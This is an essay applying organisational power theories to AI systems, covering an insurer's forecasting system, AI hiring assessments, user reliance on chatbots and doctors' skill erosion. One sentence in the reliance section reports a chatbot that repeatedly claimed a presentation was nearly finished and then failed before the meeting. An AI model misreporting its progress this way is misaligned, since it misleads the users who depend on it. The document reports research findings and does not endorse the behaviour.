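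A department's power depends partly on how well it copes with uncertainty, meaning a lack of information about the future that makes the outcomes of choices hard to predict. A department can cope by preventing a problem, forecasting it, or absorbing it, which means dealing with its effects after it happens. In a factory, these would correspond to servicing machines on schedule, predicting which machine will fail next, and repairing one that has just failed.

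A department's power also depends on its centrality, which has two parts. Pervasiveness is how many other departments its work connects with. Immediacy is how quickly and how badly the organisation's final output would suffer if that work stopped. A payroll office deals with every department, so it is pervasive, but the factory could run for some days without it. A team that runs the only packing line may deal with just two departments, but if it stopped work, deliveries could stop within an hour.

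The last condition is substitutability, or how easily the organisation could get the same work done by someone else. This is close to Emerson's "availability", and the other two conditions together cover much of what he calls "motivational investment". The main difference is that motivational investment includes any reason for wanting something, while Hickson and colleagues tie the want to the organisation's workflow.

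A group gains power from uncertainty when other people depend on it to deal with that uncertainty. A maintenance crew has leverage because others would lose its repairs if they fell out with it. If the crew couldn't repair the machines, it would face just as many breakdowns, but nobody would have a reason to accommodate it. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that a department becomes powerful by having a difficult job.

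### How well the theory has held up

Hickson's team tested the theory on small breweries and then on packaging factories, because each firm had the same easily understood set of departments. *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) reports the test. Hickson later wrote that the project used several methods of collecting data, took 22 months of working time and produced clear results, but he was judging his own theory and gave no figures for the results. He thought the paper was popular because it expressed the "intuitively obvious" in a usable way, so people may have found the theory convincing partly because they already half believed it.

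Other researchers have had mixed results. A 1988 study by Cohen and Lachman of 27 units in nine Israeli clinics found that coping with uncertainty and pervasiveness were both related to power, according to an abstract on ScienceGate. Dulz's thesis, *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence*, found no significant relation between perceived uncertainty and power in the sales, manufacturing and engineering departments of twelve manufacturing firms. We would expect this if uncertainty alone gives no power, but with only 36 departments the study may have missed a weak relation.

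Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified one. In the modified version, how much power the three conditions give a department depends on whether it controls the strategic contingency. For example, a finance office might be central, skilled and hard to replace but gain little power if an outside committee makes all the decisions that matter to other departments. Saunders found partial support for this version.

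Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, raise a more serious difficulty for Emerson's approach. They argue that a department's power comes from its place in the whole organisation's division of labour, not from its balance of dependence with each other department, and they report findings that support this. Suppose the team that cleans an insurer's records sends its work only to the forecasting team, which sends forecasts to everyone else. Looked at in pairs, the cleaning team has leverage over only one team, but its mistakes would spread through the whole company. Emerson's approach can handle this if one counts indirect dependence, but then the two-party equations are no longer enough on their own.

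How researchers measure power can also affect what they find. Clark describes a study of twelve industrial firms in which Charles Perrow asked staff to rank the power of sales, production, research and development, and staff services. Sales ranked highest, which Perrow attributed to its handling of uncertainty about customers. Clark objected that Perrow had treated staff's opinions about power as its real distribution. The staff may not even have meant the same thing by the word. This objection does not show that sales was weak, and a department may get its way simply because everyone believes it is powerful.

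### When a summary replaces the evidence

Much of the uncertainty that AI systems handle reaches other people as a summary or a single number. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. (Hickson and colleagues use "absorption" differently, to mean dealing with a problem after it has happened.) The recipient can accept or reject the conclusion but is poorly placed to check it.

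An insurer, for example, might have to estimate how much it will pay out in claims next year. A forecasting system reads its records of 40,000 claims and produces different totals depending on how its operators set it up: £495 million in one run, £512 million in another and £530 million in a third. The operators send only the middle figure to the finance director, who uses it to decide how much money to set aside. The finance director doesn't know that the operators chose between figures that differed by as much as £35 million.

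An actuary, who estimates such risks for a living, could have done the same thing with a spreadsheet, so AI didn't create this kind of influence, but it can change who has it. If the actuary's memo explained that storms had pushed up last year's claims, the finance director could question that explanation. If the system's operators send only a number, the director has less to question. A fluent explanation beside the number may help, but only if it accurately describes how the system reached that number.

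In a 2007 study, Niv Ahituv and Nava Carmi proposed measuring a unit's relative power by the information it possesses. March and Simon's idea suggests that the measure should also count what a unit knows about the evidence behind a figure. The operators and the finance director both have the figure of £512 million, but only the operators know about the other two runs.

### An insurer replaces its forecasters

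Suppose the same insurer once relied entirely on its actuaries to forecast claims. If it assumed that next year's claims would equal this year's, it would typically be wrong by £50 million. The actuaries' forecasts are typically wrong by £15 million. Then the insurer buys an AI system from a vendor, and the typical error falls to £10 million. A few employees, whom I will call the operators, prepare the records for the system, run it and pass on the results.

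We can score how far the insurer relies on each of these parties by estimating three numbers between 0 and 1.

- **Coping** is the share of the original £50 million error that would return if the party stopped work and nobody stepped in. Without the actuaries, the old error would have risen from £15 million to £50 million, which gives 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7.
- **Centrality** is a judgement about how many departments use the forecast and how soon they would notice its absence. The actuaries produced a forecast every quarter, which gets 0.5. The AI system produces one every night, and the pricing software uses it the next morning, so it gets 0.9.
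- **Hard to replace** is the share of the party's work that the insurer could not get elsewhere in time.

Multiplying the three gives a score.

| Party | Coping | Centrality | Hard to replace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuaries, before | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Operators, before (then ordinary data staff) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Vendor, before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actuaries, after | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
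| Operators, after | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Vendor, after | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

The actuaries have lost most of their importance, though they are as skilled as before. They still catch some of the system's mistakes, but without them the typical error would rise only from £10 million to £15 million. The operators have gained more than anyone, though none of them could forecast claims unaided. If they stopped preparing the records, the system would work from stale data and the typical error would rise to £40 million. Few other people know which of the insurer's old records use a different code for flood damage.

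The operators' 0.38 is also higher than the actuaries' score ever was, partly because the insurer now uses its forecasts more. A quarterly report can be a week late, but if a nightly forecast fails, staff have to set the next morning's prices without it. Faster and cheaper forecasts may therefore increase the power of whoever keeps them running, even if their accuracy doesn't change.

The coping numbers add up to more than 1 because the insurer needs both the vendor's system and the operators' work, and either party could stop the forecast alone. As with the hospital's numbers, multiplying is only one possible rule, since Hickson and colleagues wrote only that some combination of the conditions produces power. With averaging, the actuaries' score would fall only from 0.67 to 0.6, but an equally central and irreplaceable team that dealt with no uncertainty would score 0.57, which contradicts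 the claim that power comes from coping. Clark complained that the theory doesn't specify how central or irreplaceable a unit must be, and the example has the same weakness.

The scores also measure only the insurer's dependence on the operators and the vendor. Emerson would subtract their dependence on the insurer. An operator whose skills are specific to the insurer's records may badly need the job, while the vendor has a hundred other customers. If we put the operators' dependence at 0.3 and the vendor's at 0.05, the vendor's power advantage over the insurer is 0.17 and the operators' is only 0.08. For the same reason, an employee who has become vital to an employer can still find it hard to ask for more money.

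### The people who say what the output means

The actuaries could resist this decline by becoming the people who interpret the forecast for everyone else. Fred Goldner's 1970 study, which Clark reports at length, suggests how valuable that role can be. Goldner examined a company's industrial relations unit, which negotiated with the union and handled workers' grievances. Other managers could read the union agreement themselves, but the unit kept persuading them that the clauses did not mean quite what they appeared to mean, and that only the unit could interpret them.

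Goldner concluded that a group must control how others apply its knowledge, not just possess it. The unit had other advantages. It was a local branch of a central function in a company that otherwise left decisions to local managers, so it escaped the normal chain of command. Its productivity was hard to measure. It was also the only route to the union and a go-between for some departments. It often clashed with the operations managers, especially over tasks that each side considered its own.

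An insurer's actuaries could hold a similar position between the AI system and the people who use its forecasts. When the system predicts higher claims in one region, an actuary can tell the pricing department to ignore the increase because a single storm caused it. The department's staff see the same forecast but have little basis for arguing, so the actuary decides how they respond to it.

The comparison with a union agreement is imperfect because the text of an agreement stays the same until the two sides renegotiate it, whereas a vendor may update its system several times a year. An update can suddenly make an interpreter's knowledge of how the system behaves useless, but it also creates new confusion for someone to interpret. Whether updates weaken or strengthen the interpreters' position probably depends on whether the vendor warns them before it warns everyone else.

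A rule can put the actuaries back in a strong position more directly. Suppose the insurer decides that nobody may use a forecast until an actuary has signed it. The actuaries could then refuse to sign, which would bring back the whole £40 million of error that the system removed. Their coping number rises to 0.8 and their score to 0.58. The higher score lasts only while they can refuse in practice. If managers can easily find another actuary who will sign, the "hard to replace" number falls to perhaps 0.1, and the score returns to 0.07.

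These predictions come from a theory that researchers developed in factories and offices without AI. Yasseri and colleagues note that explicitly sociological research on people and machines is still fairly limited. They recommend studying how an organisation's rules and incentives, and its staff's opportunities to contest decisions, affect what happens. They also describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) whose design could be adapted for an office. Pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control, some with help braking and steering. The researchers kept observing the drivers after switching off the help, and found effects on how readily they gave way to each other that the researchers would have missed if they had measured only immediate performance. An insurer could suspend its system for a fortnight and record whom the other departments went to for help.

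### If every vendor sells much the same model

One objection is that the vendor's importance will not last. If several companies sell systems that forecast equally well at low prices, the insurer can replace any of them within days. If the vendor's "hard to replace" number drops to 0.1, its score falls from 0.22 to 0.07, the same as the sidelined actuaries'. In both strategic contingencies theory and Emerson's theory, being easier to replace reduces power.

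The usual reply is that, as with the hospital's locally adjusted system, a rival's model is a poor replacement until someone has repeated the work of fitting it to the insurer's records and procedures. This seems right, but whether the vendor benefits depends on who holds the parts that are hard to reproduce.

If the vendor stores the corrected records in its own format and wrote the software that connects everything, its "hard to replace" number might be 0.8 even when rival models are plentiful, and its score would be 0.58. If the insurer keeps the records in an ordinary format and its own staff wrote the connections, the vendor's score stays at 0.07 and the operators' stays at 0.38. Cheap models can therefore move power from the vendor to the operators without making the insurer much freer.

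The operators have the same reason as Crozier's maintenance workers not to write down how it all works. They may put off documentation only because they are in a hurry, as people often do, but the insurer ends up just as dependent on them.

Interchangeable models also help less if all of them fail in the same way. If every available system learned mostly from years without a major flood, the insurer can switch vendors freely and still be unprepared for one. When a flood comes, the insurer depends on the people who can absorb its effects: the claims staff who visit damaged houses, and whoever can find more of them at short notice. They may gain importance as the forecasting team, whether human or automated, loses it.

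### What managers get out of it

Strategic contingencies theory compares departments with one another and explains much less about the people above them. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) make a related criticism of research on computers at work, which they think has focused on cooperation among workers and neglected their relations with management. They recommend labour process theory, a Marxist tradition that starts from a different uncertainty. An employer buys a person's capacity to work for a certain time, but cannot be sure how much work will result.

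Harry Braverman, who revived this tradition in the 1970s, argued that managers deal with the problem by breaking a complex job into simple steps, keeping the planning to themselves and leaving workers to carry out the steps. This makes the workers cheaper and easier to replace. On this view, the insurer's managers may have bought the forecasting system partly because the actuaries were expensive and hard to overrule. In the terms of Hickson and colleagues, they would have made the actuaries more substitutable on purpose.

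This explains why the organisation would choose to move its uncertainty from one group to another, which strategic contingencies theory leaves out. But the insurer's managers have not gained as much control as Braverman's account would suggest. They depend less on the actuaries, who could explain a forecast, and more on the operators and the vendor, who may not be able to. Critics of Braverman made a similar point, that he treated workers as passive and left out their resistance and autonomy.

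Later writers in the same tradition allowed for this. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, which relies on close supervision, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers leave workers some freedom in the hope that they will use it for the firm. Managers who can't specify the operators' job in detail have little choice but to rely on responsible autonomy. Richard Edwards described technical control, in which machinery sets the pace of work. It has since spread to offices through methods such as recording keystrokes. The insurer could apply technical control much more easily to claims clerks who follow the AI system's instructions than to operators who decide how to set it up. The same system could therefore give operators more freedom and clerks less.

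Managers also influence which uncertainties count. Clark points out that in Crozier's account uncertainty is a problem for the organisation's "controlling elite". According to O'Reilly's *Strategic Contingencies Model of Political Behavior*, a later version of the theory, by Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer, starts from the activities and resources critical to an organisation's goals. Somebody has to set those goals. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the idea of a strategic contingency is still open to an older criticism of such models, that they neglect how people in organisations use power.

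Clegg's criticism matters for the insurer because its board can change how important the forecast is. Suppose the board buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover all claims above £520 million. Underestimating next year's claims would then cost the company much less. The operators and the vendor would lose some leverage even though their work had not changed, and the insurer would depend more on its reinsurer.

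## How can an AI system influence people without threat or intent?

The insurer's forecasting system could also change how people work without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the system sets aside any claims report that describes damage as "unusual", and these reports wait an extra day for a manager. Clerks with targets to meet notice the delay within a few weeks and start writing "storm damage" instead, whether or not there was a storm. The operators never asked for this and may not know about it, but the next forecast counts ordinary leaks as storm losses.

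The political scientist Carl Friedrich named this kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937 and gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government* (1963). People foresee how another party will respond to their conduct, and they change it to get or avoid that response before the other party has said or done anything. For example, a minister may drop a plan because he or she expects parliament to reject it, so no vote takes place.

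### How an expectation can replace a threat

One way to model this is subjective expected utility, in which people weigh each possible outcome by how much it matters to them and how likely they think it is. Suppose a manager at the hospital wants to describe the AI system's mistakes at a conference. Doing so is worth 2 to her. If the vendor responded by moving the hospital to the back of the queue for repairs, she would lose 10. If she puts the chance of that at *p*, she speaks only if

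$$2 > 10p$$

She therefore keeps quiet if she thinks the chance is above 20%, even if the vendor never warned her. The vendor may never learn that she considered speaking.

The manager's estimate of *p* can come from sources other than her own dealings with the vendor. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, list three: reports from third parties, experience with similar people, and traditions that people grow up with. She may have heard a story from another hospital, or she may assume that all software companies punish critics.

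Samuel and Zelditch also thought that power becomes less visible as these expectations settle. The stronger party states fewer wishes, makes fewer threats and imposes fewer penalties, yet gets more compliance from the same resources. They called these ideas intuitions from their own observations, and built their theory to explain them. If they are right, a vendor might make the fewest threats where its customers are most compliant. Emerson's theory allows for power that nobody uses, but Samuel and Zelditch complained that it explains little about how people come to expect power to be used.

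### An act that never comes

The rule fits poorly with one of the best-known definitions of power in political science. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who silently commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A police officer who makes the same drivers turn left does have power over them, because they would otherwise have gone straight.

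Dahl measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that B does the thing if A acts, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the chance if A does nothing. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98.

Now suppose older students have told Jones that Dahl fails anyone who skips the reading. The probability that Jones reads the book is 0.99 whether or not Dahl mentions it, so M is zero, even though Jones reads it only because he is afraid of failing.

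Dahl had a good reason for making it a necessary condition of power that A's attempt comes before B's response. In another of his examples, a company's top officials always comply when the president announces a new policy, but it turns out that the head of sales suggested every policy first. The order of events shows who is running the company. It doesn't show who has power when B anticipates A's reaction, because B responds first and A may never act. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, argued that Dahl's conditions therefore exclude influence through anticipated reactions, and also influence through the manipulation of information.

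A defender of Dahl could point to an earlier act. If Dahl failed a student last year, that happened before Jones started reading, and the older students' gossip connects the two events. This defense works when a party has earned its reputation. It works less well when people expect a response from something that has never responded to them or anyone they know, as many job applicants may when they hear that an AI will assess them.

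### A system that guesses what people will accept

Anticipating what others will do can also make someone look powerful when they aren't. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on foreign policy and tax votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank highest without influencing anyone, which he called the problem of the chameleon.

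AI systems that learn from people's past decisions can create the same problem. Suppose managers appoint 95% of the candidates whom a recruiting tool recommends and 5% of the others. Treating the recommendation as A's act gives an M of 0.9, which looks like strong influence. But if the tool learned from the same managers' earlier choices, it may only be predicting whom they would have appointed anyway, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they are deferring to it. The employer could check by having managers make their choices for some vacancies before they see the recommendations.

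Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used Friedrich's rule to make a similar point in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. If an American president sends Congress only bills that most members will accept, Congress may pass every one, but that is no reason to think the president has power over Congress.

### Complaints that nobody makes

Bachrach and Baratz are better known for studying issues that never come up for decision. One of their examples comes from Vidich and Bensman's study of "Springdale", a small American town. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because rural values dominated the town, it traditionally decided everything by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had made a decision on the matter, but the administrators realised that the town's leaders could act against them and often did, even if indirectly and unconsciously.

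Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making. They answered the objection that researchers can't observe something that didn't happen by arguing that researchers can still observe the grievance, and the values and procedures that keep people from raising it.

The same thing could easily happen in the benefits office. Its staff may think that the AI system rejects too many people who have recently moved house, and say so to each other over lunch. They don't raise it at meetings because they know the manager can't do without the system and would have to tell them so. Someone who read only the minutes of those meetings would conclude that the staff were satisfied. An outsider would have to interview the staff, or compare what they say in private with what reaches the agenda, to learn about the complaint.

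Whether to call this power depends on the definition. For Bachrach and Baratz, A has power over B only if A and B disagree and B gives way for fear of losing something more important than the point in dispute. B must also know what A expects. Influence changes what someone does without even a tacit threat. They admitted that the line is hard to draw. A young man who obeys his rich uncle may admire wealthy men or may be thinking of his inheritance, and he may not know which. The case of the hospital manager who fears for her place in the repair queue is close to their idea of power, though the vendor has never told her what it expects. Their definitions fit the clerks' change of wording less well, because the clerks fear a delay but nobody has threatened them with one.

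### What would change if the other party changed

In a later book (1975), Nagel treated A's preferences as the cause: A has power over an outcome if what A wants helps to bring it about, whether through an order, a threat or B's guess about what A would like. Because B can guess, A doesn't have to act first. In the hospital example, if the manager would speak at the conference once the vendor welcomed criticism and she knew it, then the vendor's preferences caused her silence.

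Herbert Simon's work from the early 1950s on causation and the measurement of political power suggests a way to test this thought experiment. According to *Herbert Simon's Causality*, he identified causal structure by, roughly, changing one part of a system and seeing which relationships stayed the same. A researcher could persuade some vendors to promise in their contracts never to penalise critics, then compare what their customers say in public with what other vendors' customers say. The researcher wouldn't need to know which vendor had issued a threat, or when. If the promise changes what customers say, their expectations about the vendor were holding them back.

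This comparison can also reveal mistakes. Bachrach and Baratz mention a "rule of misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly does what they think another person wants, then learns that they misread that person or that no penalty was coming. The hospital's vendor may never have minded criticism. If so, its preferences don't explain the manager's silence, although it could end the silence by telling her that it doesn't mind.

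### Does the other party have to want anything?

Nagel's approach doesn't apply when the other party has no preferences, and some philosophers also require intentions. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* explains Rainer Forst's view that A has power over B when A can intentionally get B to think and act as A intends. Dahl, however, noted that his measure doesn't depend on what A intends, so a father has a kind of negative power over his son if the son always goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn.

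Friedrich's rule doesn't seem to require intentions. The manager considers only how likely the response is and how bad it would be, not the vendor's reasons for it. She would make the same decision if a badly written program moved the hospital down the repair queue whenever its name appeared in the news, and nobody at the vendor knew. Knowing a person's intentions helps in predicting what they will do and in trying to change their mind, but people can also learn how a program behaves from experience or rumour, as the clerks did. The rule requires only that people expect a response, even if they are wrong about it, as in the misanticipated cases.

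If stable and foreseeable behaviour is enough for influence, the weather would seem to have more influence than any government, because people carry umbrellas when they expect rain and farmers plan their year around the seasons. Bachrach and Baratz raised a similar objection to an older definition, under which people have power if others take them into account. Buyers and sellers take account of a farmer who grows 0.001% of the wheat supply, if only slightly, so almost everyone has power under that definition. Dahl avoided the problem by limiting power to relations among people, partly to keep his task manageable and partly because he found social theory about power interesting only when it deals with people.

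A better way to exclude the weather is to ask whether the response depends on what the person does. People together affect the climate, but one person carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains today. An applicant's wording, however, can change the rank that a recruiting tool gives them.

That test is too broad, because even thin ice responds to what people do by breaking under them. It also helps to ask whether anyone sets how the thing responds and could set it differently.

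| What people adapt to | Does its response depend on what they do? | Does anyone set how it responds? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | No | No | A background condition |
| Thin ice | Yes | No | A hazard |
| A speed camera | Yes | Yes, the police | A rule that influences drivers |
| An AI tool that ranks job applications | Yes | Yes, at least in part | A system that influences applicants |

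The last row includes "in part" because a tool that learned from past applications may reward features that nobody chose. If it also keeps learning from new applications, its responses will change as applicants change, even if no employee adjusts it, which is another way it differs from thin ice.

A system that passes both tests influences people through their expectations, but it doesn't necessarily have power. Someone who thinks that only agents hold power, as Lovett and Pettit do, could accept the whole table and say that the police and the employer have the power. The political scientist Keith Dowding similarly warns, in a passage that *Power and Luck* quotes, that mapping the structure of power doesn't mean "that structures have power".

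### Applicants who think an AI is judging them

The best evidence on AI comes from *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, the researchers tested whether people present themselves differently when they think an AI is assessing them. They expected people to believe that AI values analysis over emotion and intuition, and to describe themselves to match.

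In a pilot, the researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. One advertisement told applicants that an AI would assess them, and the other that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those expecting an AI averaged 4.41, and those expecting a human averaged 4.02. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on a live website, so they moved to controlled experiments.

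In the first of these, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical than those who expected a human (6.00 against 5.59 out of 7) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also thought an AI would put more emphasis on analytical qualities than a human would (5.79 against 4.19).

Another study added a group who described themselves with no assessor. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, against 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. So people also adjusted for a human assessor, but they adjusted more than twice as much for an AI.

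These were only ratings, so the researchers then gave people a reason to choose carefully by telling 1,789 participants that a ranking task would decide who could join an exclusive research pool. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last, and a total of 18 shows no leaning either way. The median was 18 for people who expected a person to assess the task and 16 for people who expected an algorithm, a small but real shift toward the analytical attributes.

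Two further experiments tested whether beliefs about AI were the cause. When participants first wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, they described themselves much as they would to a human. When asked to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they ranked the analytical attributes even lower than people who expected a human did.

This is close to a pure case of Friedrich's rule. Participants knew almost nothing about the assessor except that it was an AI or an algorithm, and it had not yet responded to anything they did. Changing only their expectations changed how they described themselves. They were reacting to AI in general, since no particular model or provider was involved, so an employer could get this effect with a tool that no applicant had heard of.

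These results are limited because most participants came from an online research panel and the studies measured how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they would work. There is less evidence from real recruitment. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken game-based tests from the recruitment company Equalture, which hadn't told them whether an algorithm or a person would assess them. The more strongly applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was weak (0.12). The researchers also cite reports of job seekers who take classes on getting past AI filters and edit their applications to "beat the bots".

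Emerson's theory would predict that people adapt more when they depend more on the result. In one study of a representative American sample, the effect was somewhat stronger among unemployed participants than employed ones, and weaker among retired people. This fits the prediction, but the pattern was only marginally significant, and the researchers had tested many personal characteristics. Only age made a clearly significant difference, with younger people adapting more.

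### Effects that nobody chose

Employers want some of these adjustments. If a firm announces that its tool scores knowledge of safety rules, and applicants study the rules, the firm has got what it wanted. But they may not want the shift towards analytical self-descriptions. An employer looking for an event planner, for example, may have hoped for imagination and tact. On Nagel's approach, the employer's preferences didn't cause the shift, and the tool may have had no preferences at all.

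The shift could still affect who gets the job. Goergen and colleagues found that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would have qualified when they expected an AI assessor but not when they expected a human. Some participants would probably have crossed that cutoff between two sittings anyway, so not all of the 27% should be attributed to AI. But the same study found larger changes when the assessor changed than when it stayed the same.

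In a 2026 article for managers based on this research, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, the same researchers warn that applicants also play down qualities such as empathy and creativity. Applicants present themselves in more similar ways, and the employer gets a distorted view of the people available. In Dowding's terms, an applicant who is naturally analytical and a company that coaches people to sound analytical are both lucky, because they gain from this without having any power over it.

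People also adapt to what an AI might learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their decisions would train an AI changed how they responded to offers, which could leave developers with a biased record of how people normally behave. These participants were anticipating how the AI would behave in future, and no one was assessing them.

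Publishers have similar reasons to adapt if many of their readers come through AI assistants. Marketers already sell advice on how to get assistants to quote a website, under the name "generative engine optimisation". Suppose a recipe site moves its ingredients to the top of the page and cuts the family stories. If an AI company had asked for this in published guidelines, the company would have got what it wanted. If the site is instead copying competitors who are also guessing, it may have cut the stories to suit a preference the assistant does not have.

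An effect may no longer count as unchosen once the controller learns about it. An employer who has never heard of these experiments doesn't choose to make applicants sound more analytical, but one who has read them can change what applicants say by editing a few sentences in the notice about AI assessment. Adding that a human makes the final decision would probably help too, but less. In the experiment that tested this, the median was 18 for AI alone, 19 for an AI with a human making the final decision, and 20 for a human alone.

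Laws in Illinois and New York City already require some employers to give notice that they use AI in hiring. If the notice accurately describes what the tool rewards, applicants can work out how to respond. But an employer could falsely claim that its tool rewards intuition. Applicants would then describe themselves as more intuitive, be marked down for it, and have no easy way to find out why.

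## How dependent on AI are people, firms and governments?

An applicant who rewords an application to suit an AI tool is reacting to the tool without relying on it. Power in Emerson's sense requires reliance, but most published figures measure only use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. In May 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced that 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI through its deals, according to a Federal News Network commentary by the procurement lawyer Michael Garland.

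Dependence on an AI system shows in how well people work without it, as in the hospital's trial shift, and in how long they need to replace it. How often they use it is a poor measure. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening could go back to cookbooks tomorrow, whereas a poisons unit that consults an AI system twice a year might have nobody else to ask.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, describe a case where heavy use of a chatbot did not mean dependence on it. The researchers, from Google and a partner firm, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One participant, a business owner they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her it had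 nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot. Her messages would have shown heavy reliance, but she had an alternative for this task, though a stressful one.

Other participants had fewer alternatives. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. The researchers found that people with less predictable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains from it. That fits Emerson's theory, since someone with nobody else to turn to would lose more without the AI. But the researchers chose people who already used AI every day and relied on participants' own accounts of its effects, so the study can't show how common Angela's position is.

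### Conversations about not coping

The study by Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, covers many conversations but reveals little about any one person. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were not obviously relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

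Three of the scales covered harms a conversation might do, one each for distorting the user's beliefs, taking over their moral judgments and taking over their personal decisions. A separate scale covered reliance on AI, which might make those harms more likely. Mild reliance meant habitual checking or some discomfort without AI. Moderate reliance meant difficulty functioning without it, and severe reliance meant being unable to function without it at all.

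The models rated 3,850 conversations as showing moderate or severe reliance. If those were all the cases in the sample, the rate was about 0.26%, or one conversation in 390. Many of these users dismissed therapy or family as no help, and some worried about message limits or about losing a conversation. About a quarter had no working support from other people, and most had some support, but with gaps. In Emerson's terms, the users who had given up on other help saw few alternatives, whether or not they were right. Anthropic sets the message limits that some users worried about, and it can change them.

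The other harms were also rare. The most common severe harm, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048%, and signs that they had taken actions they later regretted in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

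We can learn little about dependence at work from these rates, because the first model removed purely technical conversations. A programmer who could no longer do her job without Claude might never mention it, and her requests for code would probably not have reached the second model. The researchers also count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, they don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in Emerson's theory this person has lost an alternative to GPS, which gives power over them to anyone who can switch it off.

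The rates also count conversations, so one person who returned forty times in a week could count forty times. The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the conversations that humans had rated severe.

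To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe signs of harm, or of conditions such as reliance, rose over the year, but the researchers could not say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or complaints about basic mistakes may have become a smaller part of the sample as the models made fewer of them.

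Users also gave conversations with potential for harm more approval than average, so a developer that trained its models on such approval might unintentionally increase people's reliance. The researchers tested this with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, using 360 prompts written to invite answers that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers this model scored highest had little effect on how often they took over the user's judgment. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably discourage such answers.

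### Skills that fade while AI does the work

At work, the nearest alternative to an AI system is often a person's own skill. The clearest evidence that AI can erode that skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors performed without the software after they had begun using it routinely.

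*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected growth per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or large.

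The researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the review lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation, trends over time and a change in the mix of patients. The last seems the most troublesome. Once the centres had the software, somebody had to decide which patients to examine without it. If those patients had fewer growths to find, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The researchers adjusted for other factors and still found lower odds of detection after exposure (odds ratio 0.69), but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

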